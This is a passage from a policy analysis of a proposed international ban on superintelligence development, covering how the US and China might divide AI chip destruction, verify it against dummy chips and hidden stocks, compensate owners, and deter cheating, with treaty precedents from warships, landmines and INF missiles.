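| Equal shares (80% each) | 28.8 million (80%) | 7.2 million | 1 million | 7 to 1 |
| Equal remaining totals (1 million each) | 35 million (97%) | 1 million | 1 million | None |

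If each country had to destroy the same number of chips, China would lose most of its stock and the United States very little, so China would have no reason to agree. If each destroyed the same share, the present balance would remain. The United States may consider that neutral, but China would see it as a promise to stay behind for as long as the ban lasts.

If both states had to cut to the same total, they would end up equal, but the United States would scrap nearly nine chips for every one China scrapped. At the same prices as before, the US chips would have cost $1.1 trillion to $1.75 trillion, and China's at most $200 billion. The 1991 START treaty used equal ceilings, allowing the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 deployed warheads each. Scher and colleagues note that each side had to phase out more than 4,000. Both sides could accept an equal ceiling because their arsenals were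 already similar in size.

An American president might still accept equality in return for something else, such as wider inspection rights in China. A lead in chips is also worth less once nobody is allowed to use it to build superintelligence. But the lead would regain its value if the ban collapsed, and negotiators on both sides will have that possibility in mind.

Hidden chips matter more as the ceiling on each state's stock falls. If both states declared 1 million H100-equivalents but China had kept another 660,000 smuggled ones off its declaration, China would lead by 1.7 to 1. Factories also complicate the bargain, because two states with equal stocks would not stay equal if one could restart chip production sooner.

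None of these rules makes the ban safe by itself. A fair division of the cuts may persuade both states to sign, but the breakout time depends on how many chips each state keeps. One million H100-equivalents working together could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in 12 days.

### Why tranches make it safer to go first

The first state to destroy its chips risks the other not following. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour call a ban on new data centres in the United States alone "unilateral disarmament". They favour a global ban on superintelligence, but they point out that chips and present AI systems also matter in war, science and the economy. Their objection would apply even more strongly if the United States alone destroyed its existing chips. They propose an agreement that takes effect only once enough states have joined.

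A threshold of this kind protects states when they sign, but not while they carry out the cuts, since two chip-crushing machines will never run at exactly the same speed. Schelling suggested a way around this in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Suppose two people each promise to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money. If they divide the gifts into many small payments and take turns, neither risks more than one small payment.

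The same method works for chips. Suppose both states have agreed to keep 1 million H100-equivalents each, and the United States goes first. If it destroys its surplus of 35 million at once and China then refuses to act, China has five times as many chips. If the two states instead take turns in ten equal steps, the United States destroys 3.5 million at a time and China 400,000. After the first American step, the United States has 32.5 million to China's 5 million. It falls behind only after its tenth step, when it has 1 million to China's 1.4 million.

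Destroying chips in tranches is safer for China too. If China went first and destroyed 4 million chips in one step, and the United States then refused to destroy its own, the American lead would be 36 to 1. With ten tranches and China moving first each time, the lead would never exceed 7.8 to 1, which is only slightly worse for China than the lead today.

The last tranche remains the most dangerous, because neither side can respond to cheating by withholding a later one. The parties can reduce this danger by making each tranche smaller than the one before. If the United States cut its remaining stock by 30% each round and China cut its by 15%, both would reach about 1 million after ten rounds. The worst outcome for the United States would be for China to skip its last cut, which would leave the United States with 1 million against China's 1.17 million.

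Destroying chips in tranches is slow. Both states would keep large stocks until late in the process, and a change of government could interrupt it. Production would also have to stop or slow down first. The United States now adds nearly 6 million H100-equivalents each quarter, so if it destroyed 3.5 million a quarter and kept buying at that rate, its stock would still grow.

### What followed the destruction of warships and landmines

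The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty is the closest precedent for unequal powers agreeing to scrap expensive machines. Scher and colleagues cite it as an agreement that set limits below what the parties already had. The United States scrapped or abandoned 26 large warships, Britain 24 and Japan 16. Many of these ships were still under construction. The treaty limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, and Japan to 315,000. Japan had wanted 70% of the American figure and got 60%. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

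For more than a decade the powers built hardly any battleships and put much of their effort into ships that the treaty restricted less. Japan turned two of its unfinished hulls into the aircraft carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Under a limit on chips, companies and governments would have a similar reason to shift effort to improving algorithms. Leahy and Alfour predict that even a ban on new data centres would lead to this shift.

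Japan came to resent the fixed ratio. In 1934 its government demanded the same upper limit as the other two navies, failed to get it, and in December gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. Its designers were already working on a battleship of about 64,000 tons, although the treaty's limit was 35,000. Shipbuilders laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937, ten months after Japan's obligations ended, and the navy commissioned it in December 1941.

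So Japan took seven years after giving notice to get a new battleship, even though it had kept its shipyards. The ships scrapped in the 1920s would have been old by then anyway, so the long halt in construction probably limited its fleet more than the scrapping did. The halt also weakened the industry in other countries. When Britain rearmed in the late 1930s, it had to order some of its armour plate from Czechoslovakia.

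The landmine case is more recent and less encouraging. The Ottawa Convention, signed in 1997, requires members to destroy their stocks of anti-personnel mines within four years of joining. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counts 94 states that have finished, destroying more than 55 million mines in total. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have now left, the last of them in February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five border Russia, which never joined and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. The convention still has 162 members, so most states have kept their promise, but those that felt most threatened by a country outside the convention left.

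Finland is reversing its decision to give up anti-personnel mines. It had destroyed more than a million by August 2015 and reported keeping only 15,851 for training, according to the website of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. It gave notice in July 2025 that it would leave the convention, and the withdrawal took effect the following January. The Finnish army now wants to buy a million new mines from Finnish companies for about €100 million, or about €100 each, and hopes that production will start in 2028, as Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) reports. A colonel responsible for the purchase said that about half a dozen companies had the capacity to make them, including ordinary machining firms.

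Lithuania plans to make tens of thousands of mines and hopes to export some, according to Brussels Signal (2025). Poland wants to be able to mine its eastern borders within 48 hours of a threat, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland and Lithuania set to produce anti-personnel mines*. That plan requires a stockpile of mines made in advance.

| | Japan's battleships | Finland's landmines |
|---|---|---|
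| What the state gave up | 16 large warships, built or unfinished | More than a million mines |
| What it kept | Shipyards, designers and a limited fleet | Companies able to make mines, and a small training stock |
| Notice of withdrawal | December 1934 | July 2025 |
| First replacements | December 1941 | Production planned for 2028 |
| Delay after notice | 7 years | About 3 years |

Neither Japan nor Finland had destroyed the industry it needed to rearm, and the delay depended mainly on how hard the weapon was to make. An advanced AI chip is far harder to make than a landmine, and it depends more on foreign suppliers than a Japanese battleship did. A state that had closed its chip factories and lost its suppliers would probably wait longer than Japan did. If the factories were still running under its control, it could have new chips sooner than Finland will have new mines.

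## Destroying chips and proving it

A state that gives up its chips has to convince a rival that the chips were real and that nobody kept the useful parts. MIRI's draft sets out most of the steps but leaves the technical methods to an annex that negotiators would still have to write.

### From the register to the certificate

Each state would give the technical body a register of its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and the equipment that connects them. Scher and colleagues also consider a staggered schedule, with 10 days for sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for sites above 10,000, but they warn that this might give states more opportunities to hide chips.

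Once inspectors have checked the register, they can switch off the chips due for destruction and seal the racks. Moving the chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer. The body could also demand chain-of-custody records, which show who held each chip at every point from rack to shredder. If a truck went missing for an hour, someone could swap the chips, so it would be safer to bring the shredder to the data centre.

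The last step is a destruction certificate. The 1987 INF Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, offers a model. According to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, an official of the destroying state and the leader of the foreign inspection team both had to confirm in writing what they had seen. If a missile was lost in an accident, its owner had to report the loss within 48 hours, and the other side could inspect the site. Chips would need a similar rule for fires and thefts.

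Until a certificate exists, MIRI's draft counts a broken, defective or surplus chip as a working one. Otherwise a state could claim that good chips had failed, and real failures are common enough to make many such claims plausible. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. That rate is equivalent to faults in about 9% of the chips a year, or 4.5 million in a stock of 50 million, though some of the faulty chips probably worked again after a restart. Others can be repaired. One firm in China was repairing up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month in 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025).

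### Telling a real chip from a dummy

A serial number on a sticker proves very little, because the sticker can be moved. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with diverting AI servers to China. According to Fortune (2026), they allege that the group stocked a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, and that cameras filmed one defendant and a helper using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them. The alleged relabelling came shortly before a US Commerce Department check in December 2025, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). These are only allegations, but the trick is so easy that inspectors should expect it.

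Missile inspectors also had to rule out dummies. Under the INF Treaty, an inspector confirmed the type and number of items immediately before their destruction. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie describes leading a team to the Soviet test site at Kapustin Yar, where the inspectors measured a missile in its opened canister to make sure it was an SS-20.

Inspectors can test whether a chip is genuine by switching it on. Each H100 carries a unique secret key that it can use to prove its identity. A skilled state might copy the keys, so inspectors should also set the chip a hard calculation and time it, because any dummy that could perform 10^15 operations per second would itself be an AI chip. Inspectors would have to cut the test bench off from every network, or a dummy could pass the problem to a real chip elsewhere.

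This test doesn't work on dead chips, so inspectors would have to X-ray them, or open some and compare the silicon with a reference sample. X-rays could cause disputes, because chip designers might object that the images would reveal their secrets. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors installed an X-ray machine outside a Soviet missile factory, at a cost of about $40 million including research. The Soviet side worried that it would reveal secrets of a missile that the treaty allowed, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990).

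### What has to break

An AI chip is a package in which one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a base that wires them together. The package is mounted on a circuit board. Smashing only the board achieves little, because a repairer can move the package to another one. Minor damage to the logic die may not be enough either, because a chip can lose some of its circuits and still be useful. Nvidia sells H100s with 12 of their 144 processing blocks switched off.

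The shredder therefore has to shatter every logic die. It should also break the memory stacks, since memory is scarce and a defector that could make its own logic dies would want it. The US National Security Agency's standard for destroying solid-state drives that hold secrets requires particles about 2 millimetres across. Shredding to that size would break an H100's logic die, which covers 814 square millimetres, into about 200 pieces. The standard is meant to prevent data recovery, so coarser pieces would probably be enough to ruin a processor.

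The INF Treaty's rules were cruder but had the same purpose. Crews had to cut missile launchers "at locations that are not assembly joints", so that nobody could bolt the halves back together. The treaty also covered transport vehicles and training missiles. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that each side could remove the warheads first and reuse them in other weapons. The US Air Force also planned to give parts from its existing missile contracts to the Navy's cruise missile programme, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. MIRI's draft is stricter and forbids owners from salvaging or reselling any part of a chip without permission.

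The draft's definition of AI hardware includes networking, power and cooling equipment, but its destruction rule applies only to chips. Negotiators should consider extending the rule to the fastest switches and cables, which large training runs need. Power and cooling equipment has many ordinary uses, so owners could reasonably keep it. But an empty data centre with a 100-megawatt supply could run 100,000 hidden H100s, so inspectors would have to keep visiting after the chips were gone.

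### How many chips inspectors need to test

Inspectors can check for fake chips by testing a random sample. If a share f of the chips awaiting destruction is fake, and inspectors test n of them at random, the probability that they miss every fake is (1 − f)^n. With 1% fakes and 299 tests, that is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. About 300 tests therefore give a 95% chance of finding at least one fake if 1% of the chips are fake, whether the pile contains 100,000 chips or 35 million.

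| Share of fakes | Fakes among 35 million chips | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.75 million | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 350,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 35,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 3,500 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Even a 1% fraud could be very dangerous. If the United States and China each cut to 1 million H100-equivalents, the United States would destroy 35 million. Counting each as one chip, a 1% fraud would leave it with 350,000 chips that China believed were scrap. Negotiators should first decide how many missing chips they could tolerate. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, inspectors would need to test a random sample of roughly three times the size of the pile divided by the number of fakes in it. Detecting a fraud of 100,000 fakes among 35 million chips takes about 1,050 tests, and detecting one of 10,000 takes about 10,500. At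 an hour per test, the larger sample would take seven inspectors a year.

The formula holds only if a test always exposes a fake. If a test exposes a fake only half the time, inspectors need to test about twice as many chips. They also have to choose the chips themselves, from the whole pile, when the owner can no longer swap any. If all the fakes are in one of 100 warehouses and the inspectors visit ten, they have a 90% chance of missing the fraud, however many chips they test at each one. They also have to test the chips before they are shredded, because nobody can identify a chip from its fragments.

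### The missiles that inspectors never saw

Sampling can expose fakes only among the chips that a state presents, so every certificate could be genuine while a stock of undeclared chips remained intact.

The Soviet SS-23 missile shows how this can happen. The Soviet Union declared 200 of them when it signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 and another 39 when the treaty took effect, according to *The SS-23 Issue* (Hyde, 1990), a critical statement by an American congressman. American inspectors watched it destroy all 239 by late October 1989, a month before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Then, in March 1990, East Germany announced that it was destroying SS-23s of its own.

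The Soviet Union had given 72 SS-23 missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria two years before signing the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). So the inspectors never saw 23% of the SS-23s now known about. The transfer may not have broken the treaty, which covered only American and Soviet weapons, as the Los Angeles Times (1990) pointed out. Chips are much easier to ship abroad than missiles, so a ban would need to cover transfers made before it was signed.

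The best check on undeclared chips is to compare the certificates with production and sales records:

Chips unaccounted for = chips acquired − chips exported − chips retained − chips certified destroyed

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of MIRI's text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have inspectors monitor the production, packaging and assembly of memory and logic chips. Old records from each stage would give several independent counts. An H100, for example, uses one logic die and five working memory stacks, so the memory makers' shipments limit how many H100s can exist. But factories scrap faulty parts, and their records contain mistakes. A 1% error in a total of 50 million is 500,000 chips, far more than a good sample would miss.

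### How long destruction would take

Chemical weapons plants are a poor guide to how fast chips could be destroyed, because most of the delay at those plants came from handling poison safely. The army depot at Pueblo, Colorado, began destroying chemical agents in 2015 and had eliminated more than 780,000 mustard-agent projectiles by June 2023, according to Army Technology. At that rate, about 95,000 a year, destroying 50 million chips would take more than 500 years.

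Electronics recycling is a closer comparison. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, or about 16 kilograms per chip. It is uncertain how many physical chips a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents would contain, but 50 million chips at that weight would total about 800,000 tonnes. The world formally recycled nearly 14 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022. A line that shredded five tonnes an hour, for 16 hours a day and 300 days a year, could process 1.5 million chips a year with their share of the servers, so 33 such lines would need about a year. Shredding to 2 millimetres is slower, but workers could remove the chip packages first and shred only those.

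Inspectors would be harder to find than shredders. The INF Treaty capped each side's list of inspectors for this work at 200 people. If 200 inspectors each worked 1,500 hours a year and spent ten minutes on every eight-chip server, they would need about three and a half years to test 50 million chips. If they tested only a sample of 10,500 chips, they could finish in under two weeks, even at an hour per chip, and then guard seals and watch shredders. Governments would have to recruit them early. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991) concluded from the INF experience that inspectors, escorts and linguists need to be hired four to six months before a treaty takes effect. The whole job could plausibly take one to three years if the two sides have agreed on the method beforehand.

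### Why one treaty met its deadline and another ran 16 years late

| | INF Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Declared stock | 2,692 missiles (846 American, 1,846 Soviet) | Nearly 30,000 tonnes |
| Time allowed | 3 years | 10 years |
| Time taken | 3 years | 26 years |
| One-time cost to the United States | $300 million to $520 million in 1990 dollars | Roughly $40 billion |

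The Soviet Union destroyed its last INF launchers on 28 May 1991, four days before the deadline. The United States had sent 129 teams to watch the Soviet eliminations. Much of the American money went to checking that nobody built new missiles. The Congressional Budget Office estimated a cost of $55 million to $135 million for destroying missiles at US bases, and $150 million to $160 million for setting up permanent monitoring at one American and one Soviet factory. A chip treaty that left factories open would also carry the continuing expense of monitoring them.

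Chemical disarmament went much more slowly. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and should have finished by 2007, but it needed extensions and destroyed its last munition in July 2023. The programme went several times over budget, according to Task & Purpose. One cause was a dispute over the method. The military had chosen incineration without consulting the public, and the head of a citizens' commission in Kentucky said the main challenge was persuading it to neutralise the chemicals instead (Rozei 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*). Shredding electronics should provoke less local opposition, but the dispute shows the risk of leaving the method to an annex that nobody has agreed on.

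The OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, has verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical weapons worldwide. Its investigators found that Syria used chemical weapons several times between 2013 and 2018. Rozei reports accusations that Syria and Russia hold secret stocks.

### Paying the owners

Most AI chips belong to companies, unlike the missiles and nerve gas, which governments already owned. The Takings Clause of the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues mention the clause as a legal route for moving chips into monitored sites, where companies could still own and use them. If the chips were destroyed, companies would lose both ownership and use.

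The companies would have a strong but uncertain claim to compensation. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not take part of raisin growers' crops without paying, so the Fifth Amendment's takings clause protects movable goods as well as land. But in 1952 the court refused compensation to oil companies whose depots in Manila the US Army had blown up in 1941 to keep them from the Japanese. To avoid paying for the chips, the government would have to argue that superintelligence is a comparable emergency. It would probably pay anyway, because it would need the companies' records and staff to find the chips.

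American courts normally award fair market value, which excludes lost profits. They also generally ignore changes in value caused by the government's own project, so owners could claim pre-ban prices. If a chip loses a fifth of its original price each year, the average chip would still be worth about 78% of what its owner paid, because the stock is so new. At 78% of MIRI's hardware price of about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, the United States would owe about $850 billion for destroying 35 million, close to a year of its defence spending. If it destroyed only 4 million, the same number as China, it would owe about $100 billion.

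Even at $100 per chip for transport, testing and shredding, destroying 35 million chips would cost $3.5 billion, less than half a percent of the compensation.

Compensation would also give private owners a motive for fraud. At about $24,000 per H100-equivalent, an owner would receive far more for a convincing dummy than it cost to make. Governments should test a sample from each owner's batch before paying, and hold back part of the money until the sales records match the batch. Offering much less than the market price would be risky, because some owners would then sell to smugglers.

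## Whether retained chips can answer a defector

If a state breaks the ban, the others could use their retained chips in two ways. They could restart their own development, hoping to reach superintelligence first or at least not to fall behind. Or they could keep development frozen and run the models they already have, to protect computer systems, prepare for biological attacks and search for hidden data centres. Restarting would end the ban, while running existing models would leave it in place and need far fewer chips.

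The threat of a restart might also deter a state from cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works out when, and for how long, that threat could hold two rivals to a pause in AI development.

### What a cheat stands to gain

Gan considers two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind it. Both have agreed to freeze development at about the point where AI can do the work of machine learning engineers, but either can continue in secret. Each country can end up in one of four situations.

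| Situation | Formula for its value | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause (C) | (1 − p0)(Y + χZ) − d | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival never answers (T) | (1 − p1)(Y + Z) − c | 3.2 |
| Both countries race (R) | (1 − p2)(Y + χZ) − c | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances (S) | (1 − p1)Y − d | 0.6 |

Y is the value a country places on surviving, whoever controls AI, and Z is the extra value of controlling it. Gan sets Y at 1 and Z at 4. The country's share of that control when both pause or both race, χ, is set at one half. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances (p0), 20% if one does (p1) and 40% if both do (p2). Development is assumed to cost 0.8 (c) and pausing 0.2 (d). These numbers are illustrative, and Gan concedes that no evidence guides the choice of Y and Z.

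Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. It gets a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. So both advance and get 1.0 each, although each would have got 2.5 if both had paused.

Inspections can change this if a country that discovers cheating in time restarts its own programme. The cheat then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. For a cheating follower, "in time" means before it catches up with the leader's frozen model. The response window, w, is that catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. If inspections expose cheating at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of exposing it within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating stops paying when:

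m × w ≥ ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] = ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) = 0.383

Inspections also lower each country's payoff, by 27 × m in the baseline. Neither country will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from pausing together instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 a month. The window therefore has to last at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

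At the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, this kind of deterrence requires inspectors to have only a 32% chance of exposing a cheat in time. A state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A 32% chance of exposure may be enough to discourage a government that weighs its chances carefully, but it is poor protection against a project that could kill everyone. By the same formula, cutting the cheat's chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, far more than either country would pay for.

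### Why time runs out, and what would stop the clock

The follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader only six months ahead because 81% of its progress at first comes from picking up the leader's methods, and that help fades as the gap closes. But Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause and double their computing capacity every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner.

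| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of pausing, after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The catch-up time passes the critical window at month 18.9, after which the two countries would no longer pay for enough monitoring. This date depends heavily on the inputs. At half the monitoring cost, the pause could last until month 31.8, and at twice the cost it could never begin. The date would move up to month 14.8 if the leader needed one month to restart, and to month 10.9 if it needed two. So chips in sealed storage are a weaker deterrent than running ones if operators need weeks to reconnect them.

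Rivals of similar strength have less time. A follower with as many chips as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the baseline cost of monitoring. The equal chip ceilings considered earlier would bring the United States and China closer to that case, although low ceilings would also slow any cheating.

These results depend on growth in chips. Gan's proof that the catch-up time keeps shrinking requires research capacity to keep growing, and Gan lists this growth as a limitation because it is a fixed input that the treaty does not affect. Gan also tries other rates. If computing capacity doubled every three months, the last workable date would be month 10.9. In a separate exercise where only the leader pauses, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. But Gan does not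 work out what happens if the pause also stops the supply of new chips.

If growth is set to zero in the paper's equation for the follower's progress and every other value is unchanged, the follower needs about 15 months to catch up, whether it starts cheating in the first month or the sixtieth. A production cap, which MIRI's draft permits, would therefore keep the time available to respond from shrinking, without anyone having to destroy a chip. Secret advances in algorithms would cause that time to shrink again.

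Destroying chips would lengthen the catch-up time further. If both countries scrapped 90% of their stock and added nothing, the same equation gives about 24 months, because research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing capacity. But the leader would also need chips to restart, and subtracting the critical window leaves it about 17 months to do so. A state with a tenth of its chips in storage could restart in that time, but one with no chips would need three to four years because it would have to build a factory first. By this reasoning, a state could destroy most of its chips and still threaten to restart, as long as it kept some.

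Gan calculates that a leader that restarts in time could stay ahead using 0.86% of its computing capacity, compared with the 50% it devotes to research at full speed. The figure is low because the follower in the example is weak, with research equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its chips. Even if this follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out the full 36 months of the planned pause, the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses the best human experts, in month 39.6. The response window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to attack.

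### When nobody would believe the threat

A country that discovers cheating has to decide whether restarting is really in its interest. If it is not, the cheat can ignore the threat. Under Gan's formula, restarting is worthwhile only if:

(1 − p2)χZ > (c − d) + (p2 − p1)Y

The left side is the share of control the country wins back, multiplied by the chance of surviving the race. The right side is the added cost of development plus the added risk of dying in a two-way race. With the baseline values, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the country restarts.

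The result changes as the race becomes more dangerous. If p2 rises and everything else stays fixed, the two sides are equal when 2(1 − p2) = 0.4 + p2, which gives p2 of about 53%. Gan does not state this threshold, but it follows from the formula.

| Chance of catastrophe in a race (p2) | Value won back by restarting | Added cost and risk | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.20 | 0.80 | Restart |
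| 53% | 0.93 | 0.93 | No difference |
| 80% | 0.40 | 1.20 | Keep waiting |
| 95% | 0.10 | 1.35 | Keep waiting |

The people who most fear superintelligence have the least reason to count on the threat of restarting AI development with retained chips. A government that accepted the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would expect a restart to make things worse, and a rival that knew this would not expect that government to restart.

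Changing other assumptions moves the threshold, but a government that puts the risk at 95% would still keep waiting, so its threat to restart would not be credible. If one country racing alone is as dangerous as two, a restart adds no risk, and the threshold rises to 70%. If control of AI is worth twice as much as in the baseline, the threshold rises to 72%.

Fear of causing a catastrophe also removes the incentive to cheat. With the baseline values, a government gains less from a secret advance than from cooperation if it thinks its advance has more than a 34% chance of causing a catastrophe. Two governments with this fear therefore need no threat to keep them from cheating. The danger arises when one government is confident and its rival is afraid, because the confident one expects to gain from cheating and the rival can't credibly threaten to respond.

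A cheat can rarely be sure what its rival believes, and even an unlikely restart deters a little. But if the cheat thought its rival had only a 50% chance of restarting, inspectors would need a 64% chance of catching the cheat within the window instead of 32%. That would take about 2.6 times as much monitoring, which is already too expensive at the start of the pause.

Gan finds the same problem in the AI development scenario behind the model, where a race from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. If both countries do safety research during the pause, a later race becomes less deadly, and the leader's threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement works until month 10.4. Retained chips might thus become a better deterrent during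 a ban, but only if safety research succeeds, and if it went well enough, states would have less need of the ban.

### The same chips can feed a race

An earlier model takes the restart for granted. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, assume that as soon as one side discovers cheating, it abandons the agreement too. They set the value of cooperating at 1 and the value of both losing the race and a catastrophe at 0. An agreement is then stable if:

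value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × cheat's chance of winning < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state gains by cheating only if it has at least a 74% chance of winning. A rival with working chips can respond at once, which keeps the cheater's chance closer to 50%. If the rival had no chips, the cheater's chance might approach 100%, and it would then gain by cheating unless the risk of catastrophe exceeded one third. Destroying every declared chip could therefore make a hidden project more tempting to governments that worry about catastrophe but put the risk below one third.

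Aarne and Petrie also write that if deterrence fails, both sides could turn large stocks of unrestricted chips, a "compute overhang", to forbidden work at once, in an extremely fast and dangerous race. Chips with built-in locks would slow that race, but a state that secretly learned to break the locks could get far ahead while its rival's chips were still locked. The locks therefore make retained chips safer in peacetime but less useful for answering a defector.

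In a post about countries that stay outside the ban, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind MIRI's draft, expects other states to sabotage a forbidden project. But it warns that states with their own hardware may abandon the agreement and join the race if they are unsure they can stop the project. The research group Forethought similarly argues, in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, that racing may look better to a betrayed state than an exchange of attacks that wrecks both sides' data centres. Retained chips let a frightened government race instead of stopping the cheat, which could be fatal.

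### Running existing models for defence

A state could instead leave its training clusters off and use existing models to protect itself. The best-documented use is finding software flaws before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos model for this purpose. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

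But a flaw remains a danger until it is fixed. Anthropic keeps a public record of the flaws it reports to open-source projects. In early November the record listed 37,966 findings, only 217 (0.6%) of them marked as fixed, according to the security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, also reported the low number of fixes.

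Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the record covers only the open-source part of the project, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The true number of repairs is probably much higher than 217, but outsiders cannot tell by how much. For open-source software, at least, people who can check and install repairs seem to be in short supply, and more chips would mostly add to their backlog.

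Even an ambitious programme of software checks would need only a small part of the present chip stock. A model that uses 200 billion of its internal numbers for each token, or fragment of text, needs about 4 × 10^11 operations per token. If an H100 sustains 10^14 operations per second, a tenth of the speed assumed for training, it can process 250 tokens a second, or about 8 billion a year. If a thorough check of one large program takes a billion tokens, a government checking 100,000 programs a year would need about 13,000 H100s, or 0.03% of a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents. The number of programs and the tokens per check are guesses, but if ten times as many tokens were needed, the share would still be only 0.3%.

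A stock that small is also less dangerous if misused. By the training formula used earlier, 13,000 H100s would take almost two and a half years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, while 100,000 would take about four months.

Biodefence needs chips too, but again its slow steps depend little on them. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software often missed them. The team worked with suppliers to update the software, which then caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Such software runs on modest hardware. Vaccines take longer. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of that time,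 and more AI chips would not have shortened them much.

Searching for hidden data centres may need the fewest chips. The Earth's land surface covers about 149 million square kilometres, or about 6 × 10^14 pixels in satellite images with half-metre pixels. A standard image-recognition model uses about 200,000 operations per pixel, so a single H100 could examine the whole land surface in about two weeks. Recent images are harder to get than the chips needed to analyse them, and satellite images can't show what is inside a mountain. Models could also compare customs records, electricity use and the movements of engineers, but there is little public evidence of how well they find a site that a state is trying to hide.

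Better detection could still make the agreement last longer, which restarting chips cannot do. In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 31.8. If existing models running on a few thousand chips could sift inspection data cheaply enough to achieve that, those chips would help the ban more than a few million held in reserve for a race.

Defence with frozen models weakens as the forbidden project advances, however, because the defector's models keep improving while the defenders' stay the same. Existing models might keep hospitals and power grids running for the months governments need to act, but nobody has shown that they could hold off a finished superintelligence.

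States might also be tempted to use their models to attack rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that the best way to deter rivals may one day be to direct leading AI systems against them, and so against large numbers of people. They think using AI this way would make developers more likely to create strongly misaligned AI.

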